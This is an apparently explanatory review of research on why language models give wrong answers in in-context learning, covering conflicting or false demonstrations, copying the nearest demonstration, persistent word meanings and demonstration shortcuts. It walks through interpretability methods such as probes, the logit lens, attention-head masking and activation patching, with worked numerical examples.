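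Removing such heads could therefore also remove a useful ability. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave six newer models sums that were all off by one, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5. All six learned to add the extra one, more reliably with more examples. Gemma-2 9B gave the off-by-one answer to 33% of such sums with four examples and 86% with sixteen. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six heads with the same heads' outputs from a prompt of true sums, this share fell to 0% and the model went back to ordinary addition. The same replacement also hurt performance on a letter-shifting cipher and on addition in base 8, where the unusual rule is the one the user wants.

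### One wrong demonstration among several correct ones

When every demonstration follows the same false rule, together they give consistent evidence for that rule. A single false demonstration that contradicts all the others gives little such evidence. Halawi and colleagues found that GPT-J's accuracy changed smoothly as the share of false labels rose. If the loss were exactly proportional to that share, one false label in eight would lower accuracy by an eighth of the full 28-point loss, or 3.5 points.

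However, classification tasks may understate the danger of a wrong demonstration, because the model can often do them without demonstrations. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) propose that a model given irrelevant labels first solves the task and then translates its answer into the labels shown. Such a model could answer correctly despite a wrong demonstration, without comparing it with the others.

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, therefore chose two tasks that a model cannot do without demonstrations. The first is Operator Induction, where a question mark stands for plus, minus or times. Here is one of their examples, slightly shortened:

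```
8 ? 6 = 14
3 ? 5 = 8
7 ? 2 = 5
9 ? 4 = 13
6 ? 3 = ?
```

Three of the four demonstrations show addition, so the right answer is 9. The third shows subtraction, which would give 3.

The second task, Fake Word Inference, uses invented words for colours and objects. Three demonstrations might translate "zandolex" as purple and one as blue. The model then has to name the colour of a "zandolex frivenmox".

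Jiao and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Without demonstrations, the models scored 32% to 42% on the operator task, where guessing gives 33%, and 3% to 8% on the word task. With four correct demonstrations, they scored 82% to 99%. The researchers then changed the answer in one demonstration at a time, at every position. The inputs stayed the same, which matters because Qiu and colleagues showed that correct demonstrations can also lower accuracy.

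One wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58 on the operator task. Models still lost accuracy when the other seven of eight demonstrations were correct. The loss also depended on the position of the wrong demonstration, although all the demonstrations were equally informative.

Among the answers that changed from right to wrong on the operator task, 81% in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B followed the operator from the wrong demonstration. In the example above, a model that picked a wrong operator at random might write 3 (subtraction) about as often as 18 (multiplication), so the natural comparison would be about 50%, or less if some of its mistakes were in the arithmetic.

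A Bayesian calculation shows that one wrong demonstration gives a model little reason to change its answer. Suppose all three operators are equally likely at first, and each demonstration shows the true one with probability 0.95 and each of the others with probability 0.025. Each demonstration of addition then multiplies the odds of plus over minus by 0.95/0.025 = 38, and each demonstration of subtraction divides them by 38. With three demonstrations of addition and one of subtraction, the odds are 38², or about 1,400 to 1 in favour of plus. With seven of addition and one of subtraction, they are 38⁶, or about 3 billion to 1. The calculation assumes that one operator applies throughout, and the task's instructions mention only one.

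### What the probes and the logit lens measured

To find where the wrong rule enters, Jiao and colleagues first used linear probes. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states to detect whether they contain a particular piece of information. For a state h, it calculates

```
confidence = σ(w · h + b)
```

where training sets w and b, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, w · h + b = 2 gives a confidence of 0.88.

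Jiao and colleagues trained one probe per layer for each operator, using 600 prompts. Half of the prompts contained no demonstration of the operator, and the other half were split equally among those with one, two, three and four. When one of four demonstrations was wrong, the probes for the correct and wrong operators both showed high confidence, most clearly in the early and middle layers. They conclude that the model encodes two competing rules.

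But a probe can detect information that the model never uses. The state might encode that the third demonstration was a subtraction even if no later component uses that fact. The probe would still detect it, but deleting it would leave the answer unchanged. Showing that the model uses the information requires removing it from the state, for instance by subtracting the part of h that lies along w, and checking whether the answer changes.

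The probes also learned to detect only whether an operator appears in at least one demonstration, which is true of the wrong operator in the corrupted prompts. They would therefore give the same result for a model that detected the wrong operator but correctly kept it from affecting the answer. Probes trained to detect the most frequent operator would be more informative, because a confident wrong reading would then suggest that the model had misidentified which operator was most common.

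The logit lens is a stricter test in one respect. Halawi and colleagues argue that it detects only information stored in a form that the model's own output matrix can read, whereas a probe can learn to read any form. Jiao and colleagues changed the final question so that the model had to name the operation, then tracked the probabilities of the right and wrong names. Both stayed near zero until the late layers. In the last layer shown in their main example, the probabilities were as follows:

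| | Right operator | Wrong operator |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations correct | 0.532 | 0.000 |
| One demonstration wrong | 0.393 | 0.221 |

Based on these results, Jiao and colleagues propose two phases. In "conflict creation", the early and middle layers encode both rules. In "conflict resolution", the late layers select one, sometimes the wrong one.

The difference in timing may come partly from the tools. A probe is trained separately for each layer, so it can read a state before the output matrix can. Even when all the demonstrations were correct, the right operator's name appeared only in the late layers, so the late rise is weak evidence about conflict in particular. The averages in the table favour the right operator even with one wrong demonstration, so they show that the wrong rule gained support but not how it won when the model failed. Separating the prompts the model got right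 from those it got wrong would help show this.

### Vulnerability heads

Jiao and colleagues next looked for attention heads responsible for each phase. For the first, they wanted heads that attend strongly to one demonstration and whose output changes a lot when that demonstration is wrong. They measured both at the last token before the model's reply. The attention share of demonstration p is

```
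A(p) = (1 / |D_p|) Σ_{t in D_p} attention(F, t)
```

where D_p is the set of tokens in the demonstration, |D_p| is their number and F is the position before the reply. The sensitivity is

```
S(p) = ‖ o(corrupt) − o(clean) ‖ / ( ‖ o(clean) ‖ + ε )
```

where o is the head's output at F, the double bars give the length of a vector, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a head spreads 0.4 of its attention over the eight tokens of the third demonstration, an average of A = 0.05 per token. If its output is (3, 4) when that demonstration is correct and (3, 1) when it is wrong, the change has length 3 and the clean output has length 5, so S = 0.6. The head's vulnerability score is the product of A and S, 0.03. Jiao and colleagues multiply A and S instead of choosing one because the two were only weakly correlated across heads. In Qwen3-4B, the highest-scoring heads were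 mostly in the early and middle layers.

The score measures how much the output changes, but not in which direction. A head that detects the contradiction and helps the model discount it could score as high as one that spreads the error. Dividing by the clean output also inflates the scores of heads whose output is normally very small.

### Susceptible heads

For the second phase, Jiao and colleagues measured how much each head directly adds to the logits of the two operators. They define a head's susceptibility as the drop in its preference for the right one when one demonstration is wrong:

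```
susceptibility = (right − wrong) with all demonstrations correct
               − (right − wrong) with one demonstration wrong
```

Here "right" and "wrong" are the head's contributions to the logits of the right and wrong operators. A head that simply averages the evidence would have fairly high susceptibility. If it adds 1 to the "plus" logit when all four demonstrations are correct, it would add 0.75 to "plus" and 0.25 to "minus" when one of them shows subtraction. Its preference for "plus" would fall from 1 to 0.5, giving a susceptibility of 0.5, even though it would still add three times as much to the right operator as to the wrong one.

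In Qwen3-4B, most susceptible heads were in the late layers, which Jiao and colleagues take as support for the second phase. But the measure counts only a head's direct contribution to the logits, which is usually larger for late heads than for early ones. Some of the separation between the two kinds of head would therefore appear even if the model did not have two phases.

Jiao and colleagues chose this measure over activation patching because patching also picks out heads that take in the wrong rule early on. Copying in such a head's clean output removes the conflict before it reaches later heads. This objection is reasonable for studying the late phase alone. It matters less for diagnosing an error, since it is useful to find a head whose clean output restores the right answer, whichever phase it acts in. Path patching, which Ye and colleagues used, is a compromise. It can isolate a head's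 direct effect by letting the changed output reach only chosen parts of the model, such as the final logits.

### How much of the failure the heads explain

Jiao and colleagues tested both kinds of head by masking 5, 8 or 10 of them on the operator task with one wrong demonstration. The table shows the relative change in accuracy, in per cent, for the three numbers of heads in that order:

| | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
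|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +1.6, +4.9, +8.5 | +10.3, +8.4, +8.2 | −0.9, −2.3, −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.9, +0.9, +1.6 | +1.6, +1.9, +1.9 | −0.4, −2.1, −4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0, +11.1, +8.2 | +0.9, +4.3, +1.3 | −0.7, −2.2, −4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.9, +4.6, +2.0 | +1.3, +2.0, +1.4 | −0.9, −2.6, −4.9 |

The largest accuracy gains were 11.12% from masking vulnerability heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 10.33% from masking susceptible heads in Qwen3-0.6B. In Qwen3-4B, no gain reached 2%. Masking these heads almost always raised accuracy, while masking random heads always lowered it, which suggests that the two scores pick out heads that matter when demonstrations conflict.

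It is harder to say how much they matter, because the relative gain in accuracy from masking is not the share of the lost accuracy that masking recovers. As a rough illustration, suppose each model loses the overall average of 16 points. Qwen3-0.6B would fall from 84% to 68%, and a relative gain of 10.33% would recover about 7 points, or 44% of the loss. Qwen3-4B would fall from 99% to 83%, and a relative gain of 1.94% would recover 1.6 points, or 10% of the loss. If Qwen3-4B lost much less than average, the same gain could be a larger share of its loss.

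Another measurement on Qwen3-4B suggests that the vulnerability and susceptible heads account for a small share of a wrong demonstration's effect. Jiao and colleagues calculated the average entropy of the model's predictions as it wrote its reasoning, which is higher when the model is less certain of the next token. Entropy rose from 0.0952 with correct demonstrations to 0.1161 when one was wrong. Masking five vulnerability heads lowered it to 0.1148, and masking five susceptible heads lowered it to 0.1120. These reductions reverse about 6% and 20% of the rise, and both are small compared with the variation between prompts.

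Some of the larger gains may be unrelated to conflicting demonstrations. The two models that gained most were also the two weakest with four correct demonstrations, at 83% and 84%, and Llama-3.2-3B dropped to 69% with six correct ones. Masking certain heads might make these models better at the task in general. Halawi and colleagues checked for this by also removing the heads they had identified on prompts with correct labels, but Jiao and colleagues do not report such a test. The result for Llama-3.2-3B is also erratic: masking five vulnerability heads did not change its accuracy, but masking three more raised it by 11%.

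On the other hand, masking can understate the role of these heads because of redundancy and self-repair. There is also some evidence that the two kinds of head are connected. In Qwen3-4B, masking vulnerability heads lowered the scores of the top susceptible heads more than masking random heads did, as one would expect if vulnerability heads pass the wrong rule on to susceptible heads.

Masking vulnerability heads also made the position of the wrong demonstration matter less. The variance of the accuracy loss across positions fell by 12% to 23%, depending on the model and the number of heads masked. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the standard deviation fell by only 6% to 12%, so most of the position effect remained.

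The heads therefore seem to explain part of the failure in the two smaller models that gained most, but little of it in Qwen3-4B. That is disappointing, because Qwen3-4B shows the behaviour most clearly, with 81% of its new errors following the wrong rule. The susceptible heads still overlap considerably between the two tasks, so they are not just noise.

The effects may be small partly because Jiao and colleagues scored the heads at a single token before the reply, but measured accuracy after the model had reasoned step by step for up to 2,048 tokens. The model might represent both operators at the start and not select subtraction until fifty tokens later, using different heads.

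For a model that reasons in writing, it is therefore better to start with the reasoning. If it contains a sentence such as "so the operator must be minus", we can cut the text just before "minus" and treat that point as the answer position. We can then correct the third demonstration, keep the rest of the prompt and the reasoning the same, and compare the logits of "plus" and "minus". If the correction changes which logit is higher, copying head outputs from the corrected run into the original one can show which heads carried the error to that point. If it doesn't, the earlier reasoning may already imply subtraction, and we should cut the text earlier.

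## When the model does not apply the rule the prompt gives

A model can also fail when every demonstration is correct, because it copies the most similar one instead of applying the rule. Since both strategies usually give the same answer, Yang and colleagues built a task that separates them. This is a shortened example:

```
small dap = dap-il
big trum = trum-or
one fen = fen-um
many pab = pab-nak
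small one gib = gib-il-um
small many vok = vok-il-nak
big one zud = zud-or-um
big many wug =
```

The first four lines of the prompt define an ending for each of four values. The next three lines show three of the four possible combinations, and the last asks for the missing one. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", but copying the endings of the closest demonstration, "big one zud", gives "wug-or-um". Yang and colleagues drew new words and endings for every prompt, so no model could have memorised the answers in training.

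### Measuring which part of the prompt controls the answer

The first two measures compare the probabilities of the complete answers:

```
m = log P(rule answer) − log P(copied answer)

P(copy) = P(copied answer) / [ P(copied answer) + P(rule answer) ]
```

If a model gives "wug-or-nak" a probability of 0.02 and "wug-or-um" a probability of 0.06, then P(copy) is 0.75 and m is −1.1. The measure m works like the separation, but for whole answers instead of label words.

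Neither measure includes any other answer. "Small many vok" also shares a value with the question, and a model that copied its endings would write "wug-il-nak". That model could have a low P(copy) and still be wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore also report how often the rule answer ranks first among the four combinations of endings (25% by guessing) and how often the model writes it without being given candidates.

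To find out what controls the choice, they used attention blocking. They cut the answer position off from the closest ending ("-um" in the "zud" line) and, in a separate run, from the requested value ("many" in the question). They then averaged the difference between the two effects over many prompts:

```
D = average of ( |change in m with the closest ending blocked|
               − |change in m with the requested value blocked| )
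```

D is positive when the closest ending has more control over the answer and negative when the requested value does. In Qwen3-8B, blocking the ending raised m by 0.87 and blocking "many" lowered it by 10.41, so D was −9.54. In Pythia-2.8B, D was +2.38. Blocking the ending raised m from −2.1 to +2.6, which made the rule answer the more likely of the two.

D depends partly on the starting value of m. In six models that prefer the rule answer, m started between 2.3 and 9, and blocking the requested value lowered it to between about −1.5 and −3.4. m falls more when it starts higher, so a model that strongly prefers the rule answer gets a negative D almost automatically. Numerical precision also affects D, which for Pythia-12B was +3.7 in a 16-bit format and +1.9 in a 32-bit format.

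### Which models copy

Yang and colleagues tested 17 models. Six preferred the copied answer (a P(copy) of at least 0.70), eight preferred the rule answer (at most 0.30) and three fell in between. These are some of the results:

| Model | P(copy) | Rule answer ranked first | Rule answer written freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 | 1% | 0% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.50 | 34% | 6% |
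| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% |

Size does not decide which group a model falls into, since Pythia-12B copies and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applies the rule. Size does matter within some families, such as Qwen2.5, where P(copy) falls from 0.86 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.02 at 7 billion. The amount of training may matter too, because the other five copying models are all Pythia models, and Pythia-12B's training ended at 300 billion tokens. But more training isn't always enough, since OLMoE-1B-7B still preferred the copied answer after about 5 trillion tokens.

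A model can fail to write the rule answer without copying. OLMo-2-7B wrote a single ending and stopped on 63% of prompts, and wrote the copied form on only 4%.

The copying models do read the question. Yang and colleagues showed this with activation patching, replacing the internal state at the requested value with the state from a prompt that asked for the other value. The Pythia models wrote the combination this called for 59% to 69% of the time when the demonstrations contained it. When the demonstrations didn't contain it, they wrote it at most 8% of the time, compared with 26% to 91% for the models that apply the rule. The Pythia models mostly lack the ability to build a combination that doesn't appear in the prompt.

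### When each ability appears in training

Yang and colleagues used published checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, to find out when OLMo-2-7B stopped copying. By about 340 billion training tokens, the model could give each ending correctly on its own for at least 70% of prompts, and it could write at least half of the combinations that the prompt had shown. Control shifted from the closest ending to the requested value between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens. The rule answer did not rank first more often than chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion on a second set of prompts. The model began to write the right form freely at about 3.6 trillion tokens.

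The last date depends on a low threshold, the point where the model wrote the right form on 15% of prompts. At 630 billion tokens, P(copy) had fallen just below 0.5, so the model's preference between the two answers changed at the same sampled checkpoint as D. But the rule answer ranked first on fewer than 25% of prompts, which suggests that other combinations, such as "wug-il-nak", often outranked both. For part of the time between the first shift and the rise in accuracy, the model may have been moving from one copied answer to another.

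Yang and colleagues followed 17 training series in all. Seven ended with accuracy above chance, and these are the first sampled checkpoints at which each change appeared:

| Series | D below zero | Accuracy above chance | Same order as OLMo-2-7B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 630 billion | 1.7 trillion | – |
| OLMo-3-7B | 600 billion | 1.3 trillion | yes |
| Comma-v0.1-1T | 545 billion | 818 billion | yes |
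| SmolLM3-3B | 1.9 trillion | 4.1 trillion | yes, but the closest ending later regained influence |
| OLMo-2-13B | 336 billion | 2.5 trillion | yes, but D briefly became positive again |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 838 billion | 2.0 trillion | no, D stayed near zero until 2.3 trillion |
| Marin-8B | by 2.7 trillion | by 2.7 trillion | unknown, both changes came before the first public checkpoint |

In the other ten series, D never stayed below zero and accuracy never rose above chance. This fits the idea that control by the requested value has to come first, but the link between D and m would also produce some of this pattern.

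The order in which control and accuracy change also depends on the task format and the kind of training. When Yang and colleagues replaced the endings with short codes, both changed at about the same time in OLMo-2-7B, at roughly 150 billion tokens. When they trained Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, both changed within the first 20 steps. A wrong answer with a negative D may come from a model that is close to learning the rule, but the evidence is limited to one format and a few training runs.

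### Why removing the copying does not produce the right answer

Yang and colleagues switched off the five heads in each model that directly favoured the copied answer most. This raised m by 0.7 to 2.0 in Pythia-1.4B, Qwen3-1.7B and several OLMo-2-7B checkpoints, but models that had preferred the copied answer generally still did. This suggests that copying is not all that keeps Pythia from applying the rule.

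Five heads may have been too few. In a stronger test on SmolLM2-360M, they continued training with a penalty on the attention that ten copy-favouring heads gave to the closest ending. That attention dropped from about 0.33 to 0.01, but P(copy) was still about 0.56 and the model never wrote the right form. They also replaced the outputs of 16 induction heads in Pythia-2.8B. When the model was given the correct first part of the answer, this raised how often it chose the right ending from 18% to 49%. When it had to write the whole form itself, its success rate rose only from 5% to 11% of prompts.

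A hypothetical example shows how m can improve so much without fixing the answer. Suppose the copied answer has a probability of 0.20, the rule answer 0.001 and a single ending 0.50. Lowering the copied answer's probability to 0.0005 raises m from −5.3 to +0.7. The rule answer is now more likely than the copied one, but the model still writes the single ending because it is far more likely than either.

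Removing the cause of a wrong answer therefore does not always produce the right one. Copying explains why Pythia prefers "wug-or-um" to "wug-or-nak", but without the copying Pythia still cannot reliably build "wug-or-nak". This is another reason to check the right answer's own probability and the model's written output after an intervention, as well as m.

Earlier results were more hopeful. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) improved accuracy on a range of short tasks, such as forming plurals, by setting to zero the neurons they had linked most strongly to copying errors. They defined a copying error as a wrong answer that appears in the demonstrations. They identified the neurons on a separate task, counting vowels, with prompts such as "New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →", where the answer is 3. They raised each neuron's value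 from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and estimated how much this widened the gap between the copied answers and the right one.

Both results can be right. If a model can already form the plural of a noun, weakening the copied answer may let it give the right one. In Yang and colleagues' task, Pythia mostly lacks the right answer, so the intervention has little to uncover. Ali and colleagues' definition also works less well for classification. When the demonstrations show both labels of a two-label task, every wrong label counts as a copying error, whatever caused it.

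### What further training adds

Yang and colleagues then tested whether more training could supply the missing ability. They trained SmolLM2-1.7B on another billion tokens, 3% of them from synthetic documents that define endings and then answer questions about them. After 50 million tokens, about 1.5 million of them synthetic, P(copy) had fallen from 0.82 to almost zero. By the end of training, the model wrote the right form on 99% of prompts, compared with about 1% when it was trained on ordinary text alone. Adding real passages that define a term and later use it worked no better than ordinary text.

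SmolLM2-360M did not need practice on unseen combinations. Its free-writing score rose to 65% and 77% in two runs with documents that showed every combination used in their questions, and to 71% and 84% with documents that left one combination out. Practice at answering questions from temporary definitions seems to have been enough.

However, the synthetic documents had the same form as the test, and the skill was mostly limited to that form. Similar training brought five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to at least 91% on the original task, but none improved reliably on other tests of combining rules. OLMo-2-7B lost 17 to 22 points on one of those tests.

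For a different kind of training, Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite real passages as exercises that define a label, term or rule and ask a question that depends on it. Training SmolLM2-1.7B on these exercises rather than the original passages improved its classification with made-up label words by 17.6 points on question types and 3.7 on Yahoo questions, but did not change its results on the word endings. When the same model was trained on the synthetic documents instead, its accuracy on film reviews with exchanged labels fell by 3.2 points. A model that can combine definitions may therefore still struggle to follow a label that the prompt has redefined.

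### Keeping the usual meaning of a word

In that case the model relies too little on the prompt, whereas a copying model relies too heavily on one line of it. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this with prompts that give a familiar word a new meaning. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". "Forest" is right, and "hospital" fits the usual meaning. The control prompt gives the same definition to a word with weak associations, such as "class". The interference is the difference in how strongly the model prefers "forest" to "hospital":

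```
interference = [ log P(forest) − log P(hospital) ] in the control prompts
             − [ log P(forest) − log P(hospital) ] in the "doctor" prompt
```

For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, this was 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61. The model still strongly preferred "forest", so accuracy would not have revealed any interference. The average was positive in all 11 models, ranging from 1.3 to 2.7. For three of the four kinds of redefinition, interference was larger when the model had a stronger preference for the familiar answer without a definition in the prompt. The exception was redefining a word as its opposite, as in "small means big".

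Wang used these opposites to test what restores the new meaning in five small models. Copying internal states from the control prompt at three places (the word being defined, its new meaning and the word in the question) recovered 92% to 106% of the lost preference. When the state at the new meaning came from an unrelated prompt instead, recovery fell in every case. The familiar answer's logit still fell, but this was not enough, as in the copying experiments, because the right answer's logit fell much further than it did with the matching state.

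### The demonstration shortcut

A model can also go wrong by relying on what it already associates with the demonstrations' texts instead of learning how the inputs relate to the labels. In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) call this the demonstration shortcut.

They asked GPT-J to classify a news item about violent video games, whose correct label was "technology". Without demonstrations, it answered "world". With demonstrations that mostly had something to do with business, it answered "business", and with a more sports-related set, it answered "sports". Both sets had the same labels in the same order, so majority bias and recency bias cannot explain the difference. They then averaged the label probabilities over 100 articles, 25 from each class:

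| Theme of the demonstrations | World | Sports | Business | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.20 | 0.25 | **0.34** | 0.19 |
| Sports | 0.22 | **0.30** | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| World | **0.26** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Technology | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 | **0.28** |

The label that matched the theme always had the highest average, but in two cases the margin was only 0.01. Each theme had only one set of demonstrations, so the smaller differences could easily come from something else about the texts.

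Jang and colleagues correct for the shortcut by using each demonstration as a test item, with the others as its demonstrations. In simplified form:

```
reference(y) = average over i of P(y | text i, all demonstrations except i)

score(y) = P(y | test item, all demonstrations) / reference(y)
```

Suppose the reference is 0.40 for "business" and 0.20 for "technology", and a new article gets 0.34 and 0.22. Dividing by the reference gives scores of 0.85 and 1.10, so the answer changes to "technology". The full method also averages in a second reference, computed with the words of each text in random order.

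On 27 datasets, this calibration method raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 from 0.48 to 0.60 with the label words, and from 0.40 to 0.49 with numbers in their place. Calibrating with "N/A" gave 0.49 with the label words and 0.38 with numbers. Like the other calibration methods, the first method can only correct a shared preference for some labels, so its higher scores don't show that the model uses the demonstrations' labels any better.

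A task with more than two labels makes it easier to see whether a model has adopted a new mapping, because its answers can match neither the old mapping nor the new one, which is impossible on film reviews with flipped labels. Krishna Kumar also reassigned the four news topics consistently in eight demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the usual topic for 43.9% of articles and the reassigned topic for 20.8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The other 35% of its answers matched neither, so the demonstrations disrupted the old mapping without establishing the new one.

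### Finding the mapping and applying it

A model may fail to follow redefined labels because it hasn't worked out what they stand for, or because it has but doesn't use that information when it answers. In *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the first step abstracting a mapping and the second applying it. They looked for each step in Mistral-7B, using film reviews with unrelated label words such as "foo" and "bar".

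For the first step, they collected internal states from many prompts, found the directions along which the states varied most, and read these directions with the logit lens. In the middle layers, and most clearly in layer 15, one direction corresponded to words such as "happy" and "sad", although the labels had no such meaning. Adding more of the negative direction to the state steadily raised the logit of the label that stood for "negative" and lowered the logit of the other label.

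This shows that the model represents sentiment and that later layers turn it into a label. It is weaker evidence that layer 15 contains the mapping from sentiment to label, because "happy" and "sad" describe the reviews, and the direction does not encode which of them goes with "foo". A model that recognised good and bad reviews but had not learned the labels could have the same direction.

The evidence for the second step is stronger. About 5% of the attention heads noticeably affected the answer. These heads were mostly in layers 18 and 19 and attended mainly to the label words that matched the test item. Sun and colleagues swapped the attention these heads gave to the two labels. Doing this in 20 heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 11%, while swapping attention between random words had little effect. Guessing between the two labels would have given about 50% accuracy, so 11% suggests that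 the model usually gave the label that the heads now attended to.

Training 32 of these heads in Mistral-7B on tasks with arbitrary labels raised average accuracy on four classification datasets from 69% to 84%. Training 32 randomly chosen heads gave 76%, and training the whole model gave 73%. The gain suggests that the model often failed to apply the mapping, though training can also make up for a fault elsewhere.

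The sentiment direction can also help show whether the model misread the fifth review or failed to match it to the right label. If the review falls among the good ones along this direction, but the heads in later layers attend mostly to the label for bad reviews, the matching is at fault. Moving their attention to the label for good reviews should then change the answer.

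## How far a diagnosis holds for other models and tasks

Suppose someone has traced the wrong answer "negative" in the film prompt to the label word of the fourth demonstration, and has found the attention heads in Qwen3-4B that carry it to the answer position. How much of this diagnosis they can reuse elsewhere depends on what they expect to stay the same. They might expect only that a similar prompt will mislead another model too. They might also expect the same kind of route, for example from the review to the label word and then to the answer position. The strictest expectation is that the same layers and heads will be responsible.

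Outputs are enough to show that a failure recurs, but showing that it follows the same route in two models requires intervening inside both. Two failures can involve literally the same heads only if they occur in one model, or in a model and a version trained further from it. Separately trained models start from different random values, and the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-1B has no particular relation to head 5 in layer 10 of Llama-3.2-1B. One can compare heads across such models only by what they do and how deep in the model they are.

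### Does the failure recur?

Fixation recurs across small base models. In three models and four tasks, Liu found gaps of 64 to 100 percentage points between prompts with balanced labels and prompts with eight identical wrong labels. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the three, had a gap of at least 93 points on every task, so the failure does not appear to weaken in models up to that size.

Most people, however, use instruction-tuned models, which receive prompts inside a chat template, fixed markup that separates the user's turns from the model's. Liu tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On raw prompts without the template, the models did 52 to 87 points better with balanced labels than with identical wrong ones. With the template, Llama's gap shrank to 18 points, and Qwen did better with the identical wrong labels.

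Liu measured Qwen's result from logits and suspects that the template changes the model's output distribution. That is plausible, because a chat model may begin its reply with "The animal is". The logits of "dog" and "cat" at the first position would then be a poor guide to the answer it would write. Whatever the reason, the same weights can behave differently in the two formats, so it is best to diagnose an error in the format where it occurred.

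Weaker effects vary between models too. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It measured how far the mix of labels a model predicts is from the true mix:

```
distance = ½ Σ_y | share of answers y − true share of y |
```

If three labels are equally common and a model gives them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the distance between the model's mix of labels and the true mix is about 0.27. Among prompts with one demonstration, those with an "entailment" demonstration consistently had the smallest distance. But on one dataset, MNLI, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 came closer to the true mix with no demonstration. Whether to include a demonstration therefore depends on the model, even when the best label for a single demonstration is known. Guo and Yuan's label pairs are a more extreme case of results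 depending on the model, since they collapsed in one model lineage and worked in another.

### Does the same kind of route carry it?

The anchor pattern has some support beyond the models in which Wang and colleagues first found it. Blocking gave similar results in LLaMA-33B with "A" and "B" as labels. The researchers used this larger model because GPT2-XL and GPT-J did little better than guessing with those labels. With eight demonstrations per class, LLaMA-33B classified 83.0% of film reviews correctly, and attention to the label words in later layers again predicted the answer.

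This partly answers the objection that GPT2-XL performed its tasks too poorly to show how a competent model works. But it covers only one dataset, and the averages come mostly from correct answers. Wang and colleagues ran their analysis of confused labels only on GPT2-XL, so there is broader evidence for the route than for the error diagnosis they based on it.

Fixation gives a less clear picture. Liu repeated the patching experiment in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, as Pythia-1B does. These are the recoveries in the two models:

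| Layers copied | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 47.8% (layer 7) | 6.7% (layer 14) |
| Three layers | 98.4% (7, 10, 11) | 41.9% (9, 14, 15) |
| Five layers | | 89.2% (7, 9, 10, 14, 15) |

Liu calls the two circuits qualitatively identical, which is too strong. Copying all 16 layers would close the whole gap in either model, so the circuits can be distinguished only by how few layers are enough and where those layers are. Pythia needs three, centred on the middle of the model, while Llama needs nearly a third of its layers, and its strongest one is near the end. The comparison confirms that the same failure can occur in both models, but provides little evidence about whether it takes the same route.

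Llama's layers also depend heavily on one another. If their effects added up, five layers that each close at most 6.7% of the gap would together close at most 33.5%. Testing Llama one layer at a time would have made every layer seem unimportant. Part of this dependence may come from measuring probabilities instead of the separation.

Even within Pythia, the evidence for transfer is limited to new orders of the same eight demonstrations. Liu checked the three layers on these reordered prompts and found an average recovery of 102.9%. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one order, but not that it would hold for other demonstrations.

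#### Exchanging states between prompts with different labels

The best evidence for a shared route comes from Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*. To test their proposal that a model solves the task first (inference) and then translates its answer into the labels shown (verbalisation), they combined two runs of the same task:

1. Run a prompt whose labels are "true" and "false", and to which the model answers "true".
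2. Run a prompt that uses "cat" for true and "dog" for false, with a different test item, to which the model answers "dog".
3. Copy the state at the answer position in one layer from the "true" run into the "dog" run, and let the later layers continue.
4. Record the answer.

If the model still answers "dog", the copied state had no effect. If it answers "true", the state carried its own label word. If it answers "cat", which neither run produced, the copied state supplied the answer and the receiving prompt supplied the word for it.

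In Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, copying the state in layers 1 to 17 mostly left the answer at "dog". Copying it in layers 18 to 20 changed the answer to "cat" at least 70% of the time with nearly all the label words tested. From layer 21 on, the answer gradually shifted to "true". So by about layer 18, the model has usually computed the answer but not yet selected the word for it.

Tao and colleagues found the same sequence in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, and on five datasets covering inference between sentences, film reviews and news topics. Within each model, the change happened in similar layers across datasets. The results were somewhat messier for news topics, which had four labels. Some copied states made the model write words from neither prompt, such as "science" and "technology" where the original label was "sci/tech", which suggests that the answer was transferred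 but not converted into the right word.

To test whether the copied state contained only the content of the test item, leaving the later layers to solve the task, Tao and colleagues kept the labels the same and changed the task. In one version, the demonstrations in the first run sorted texts by whether they came from government files or fiction, while the task in the receiving prompt was still to judge whether one sentence followed from another. If the copied state held only the text, the receiving run would output the answer to its own task for that text. In all but one setting, it instead output the answer to the first run's task clearly more often than chance. The peaks were less consistent than in the experiment with new label words, so this result supports the account but does not show exactly which layers are involved.

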